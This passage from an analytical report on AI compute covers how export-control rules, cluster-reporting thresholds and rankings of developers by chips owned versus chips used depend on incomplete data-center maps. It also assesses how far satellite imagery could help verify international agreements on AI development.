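Even a correct user label may not settle whether a license is required, because that can also depend on what the chips are used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems. ByteDance might therefore need a license to train an advanced model on a set of chips but not to recommend TikTok videos with them.

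The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. It exempts companies with US headquarters or a US parent if they meet reporting requirements. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

Nvidia has reportedly imposed its own limit on its partners, a 51% non-Chinese quota (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). If the quota applies to each partner's capacity, Chinese customers could still rent up to 49% of it.

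The conclusion that American companies have far more AI compute than Chinese ones holds despite all this uncertainty. Named US companies owned about 15.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Even if Chinese companies used all 1.12 million H100e that belonged to Chinese customers and all 3.36 million with "other" owners, they would still have had to rent about 5.6 million H100e from the named US companies to draw level. That is more than Google owned.

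These gaps rule out any precise estimate of how much compute export controls have kept from Chinese developers. Counting only chips in China understates the compute those developers have, and nobody has a reliable total for what Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

### Ranking developers by chips owned and chips used

Rented compute has an even larger effect on company rankings. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

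| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent | Used by the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 million H100e |
| Google DeepMind | About 5 million H100e | 1.58 million H100e |
| Anthropic | Little, since it mostly rents | 1.19 million H100e |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Over 1 million H100e | 1.00 million H100e |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million H100e | 0.62 million H100e |

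OpenAI is first by use and close to last by ownership. SpaceXAI is the reverse: it owns far more than OpenAI or Anthropic but uses the least of the five. (Its two figures come from separate estimates of largely the same chips, so the difference between them means little.)

A ranking based on well-known campuses would also be wrong, because maps capture a larger share of the compute of companies that build a few huge sites for themselves. An analyst who compared Colossus 1 and 2 with OpenAI's Abilene campus would conclude that SpaceXAI had more than twice as much compute as OpenAI, when it had about a third as much.

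Even the ranking by use is uncertain. The 90% intervals overlap for seven of the ten pairs among the five developers. In the other three pairs, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had more compute than SpaceXAI. The order of the top three and Meta's place behind them are best guesses.

Rankings by use also go out of date faster. If SpaceXAI had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic at the end of 2025 instead of in May 2026, Anthropic would have had 4.7 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, up from 1.9 times. The ranking by owner would have stayed the same because SpaceXAI would still have owned the chips.

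A government needs the ranking by use to judge who could train the next leading model, but it needs to know the owners and operators if it has to shut down a training run, so that it knows whom to call. The public evidence about owners and operators is much better than the evidence about who uses the data centers.

### Rules that count compute at one site

The best-known attempt to regulate individual clusters was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set a different definition, a cluster counted if its machines met three conditions:

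- They were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Network links of over 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- Their theoretical maximum was at least 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Dividing 10²⁰ by the H100's peak 8-bit speed gives about 50,500 H100e. (The order didn't specify 8-bit operations, and at 16-bit, the threshold would be about twice as many H100e.) With B300 chips at Dalton's ratio of compute to power, a site would reach 50,500 H100e at 44 MW. A single building at Abilene holds two and a half times that much compute.

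A rule like this can miss compute that a developer spreads over several sites. Thirty 40 MW sites would have about 46,000 H100e each, so none would count as a large cluster. Together they would have 1.38 million H100e, 27 times the threshold.

Using a map to apply the rule can also produce false alarms. If two tenants in a colocation building each have 30,000 H100e on separate networks, the map may show one site with 60,000, even though neither tenant has a cluster above the threshold.

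The order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At 30% utilization, a cluster exactly at the site threshold would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The thirty smaller sites, if fast links connected them, would take about a day and a half. The developer would therefore have had to report the model, even though no single site met the site threshold. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also has a training compute threshold, set at 10²⁵ operations.

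| What the rule counts | Example | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connected chips in one data center | 2023 order, clusters | The chips and network at the site |
| Compute supplied to certain companies, at one data center or several linked ones | November 2026 export rule | The customers, their parent companies and the links between sites |
| All the compute a developer uses | A cap on each developer's total | Every site and every user |
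| Operations used to train a model | 2023 order, models; EU AI Act | The chips used, for how long and at what utilization |

The later rows omit less compute, but maps are less useful for checking them. The export rule defines linked data centers as facilities that a network joins into a unified whole, so applying it requires knowing about connections that satellite images don't show. A developer's total depends on user labels, which are the weakest part of the public record.

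A map of data centers can at most give an upper limit on a developer's training compute, and an incomplete map sets that limit too low. An analyst who counted only Abilene at the end of 2025 would have put OpenAI's largest possible 100-day run at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The limit would be nearly seven times as high using Epoch AI's estimate of all the company's compute. A regulator relying on the lower figure could dismiss a training run as impossible when the developer had enough chips for it.

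Developers know their own training compute and don't need a map to report it. Rules based on training compute therefore work well as long as developers report honestly, but checking those reports is harder.

### What verification proposals expect from satellite images

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor advanced AI development, and countries would want to check each other's compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals. The table shows how many of them include each measure.

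| Measure | Proposals, out of 8 |
| --- | --- |
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| A registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Satellite images | 6 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Inspections of suspect sites on demand | 6 |
| Reports on how chips are used | 5 |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | 2 |

Most of the proposals use satellite images in a limited role, mainly to help find undeclared sites. Countries would declare their existing data centers, and a registry would track new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Inspectors and technical devices would check what the chips were doing.

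Only two proposals include identity checks on cloud customers, even though the user is often unknown. Leaving these checks out makes some sense, because inspectors who can check the work on every chip may not need to know which company is renting it. Under such an agreement, missing sites would matter more than hidden users, whereas hidden users matter more for export controls.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents the optimistic case for satellite imagery. Satellites can see large data centers and their power lines, and can monitor them continuously without anyone entering the site. The images are less precise than an inspection but can reveal major differences between what a country has declared and what it has built. Electricity data could also help, because they are less sensitive than other intelligence and so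 easier to share.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite monitoring as highly feasible and ready within a year. Thermal images could also show whether a data center is in use, because constantly running chips may keep it within a narrow temperature range all day. But the images probably couldn't distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and they might not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

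Others would rely on imagery even less. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six main layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements to chip features, monitoring devices and methods that rely on people. They consider these supplements most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. But they expect that countries could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work. If countries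 needed an agreement soon, they might have to depend on imagery more than Baker and colleagues would like.

The disagreement is largely about how small a data center can be and still matter. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors can monitor each chip in a declared site however low the threshold is, and a registry can track each new chip. But undeclared chips become harder to find because small sites are difficult to recognize. Satellites could therefore help a lot in verifying an agreement concerned only with sites the size of Colossus 2, but hardly at all if the concern is a few cabinets.

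Part of their evidence is out of date. They cite the 15% coverage of Epoch AI's map at launch, but the current estimate is 46%. The increase supports the optimistic view for large sites, but not for small ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that if a registry captures every new chip, countries need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Any chips that stayed hidden would quickly become a small part of the world's compute. If the world's stock of AI compute kept roughly tripling each year, as it did in 2025, the chips that existed at the start would make up about a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two.

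That calculation assumes that chip production keeps growing. Two of the eight proposals would cap production, which would keep the old chips a large share for longer. A shrinking share also doesn't make the hidden chips less capable. If researchers find ways to train dangerous models with less compute, a stock that was too small to matter at the start could later be large enough to train one.

A public map would be most useful at the start of an agreement, when countries submitted their declarations. Inspectors could compare each declaration with the map and ask about any site that appeared only on the map. If a country left out three sites and each had a 46% chance of being on the map, the chance of finding at least one would be about 84%. The real chance would probably be lower, because a country would be more likely to leave out a few halls in an older building than a large campus that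 anyone can see.
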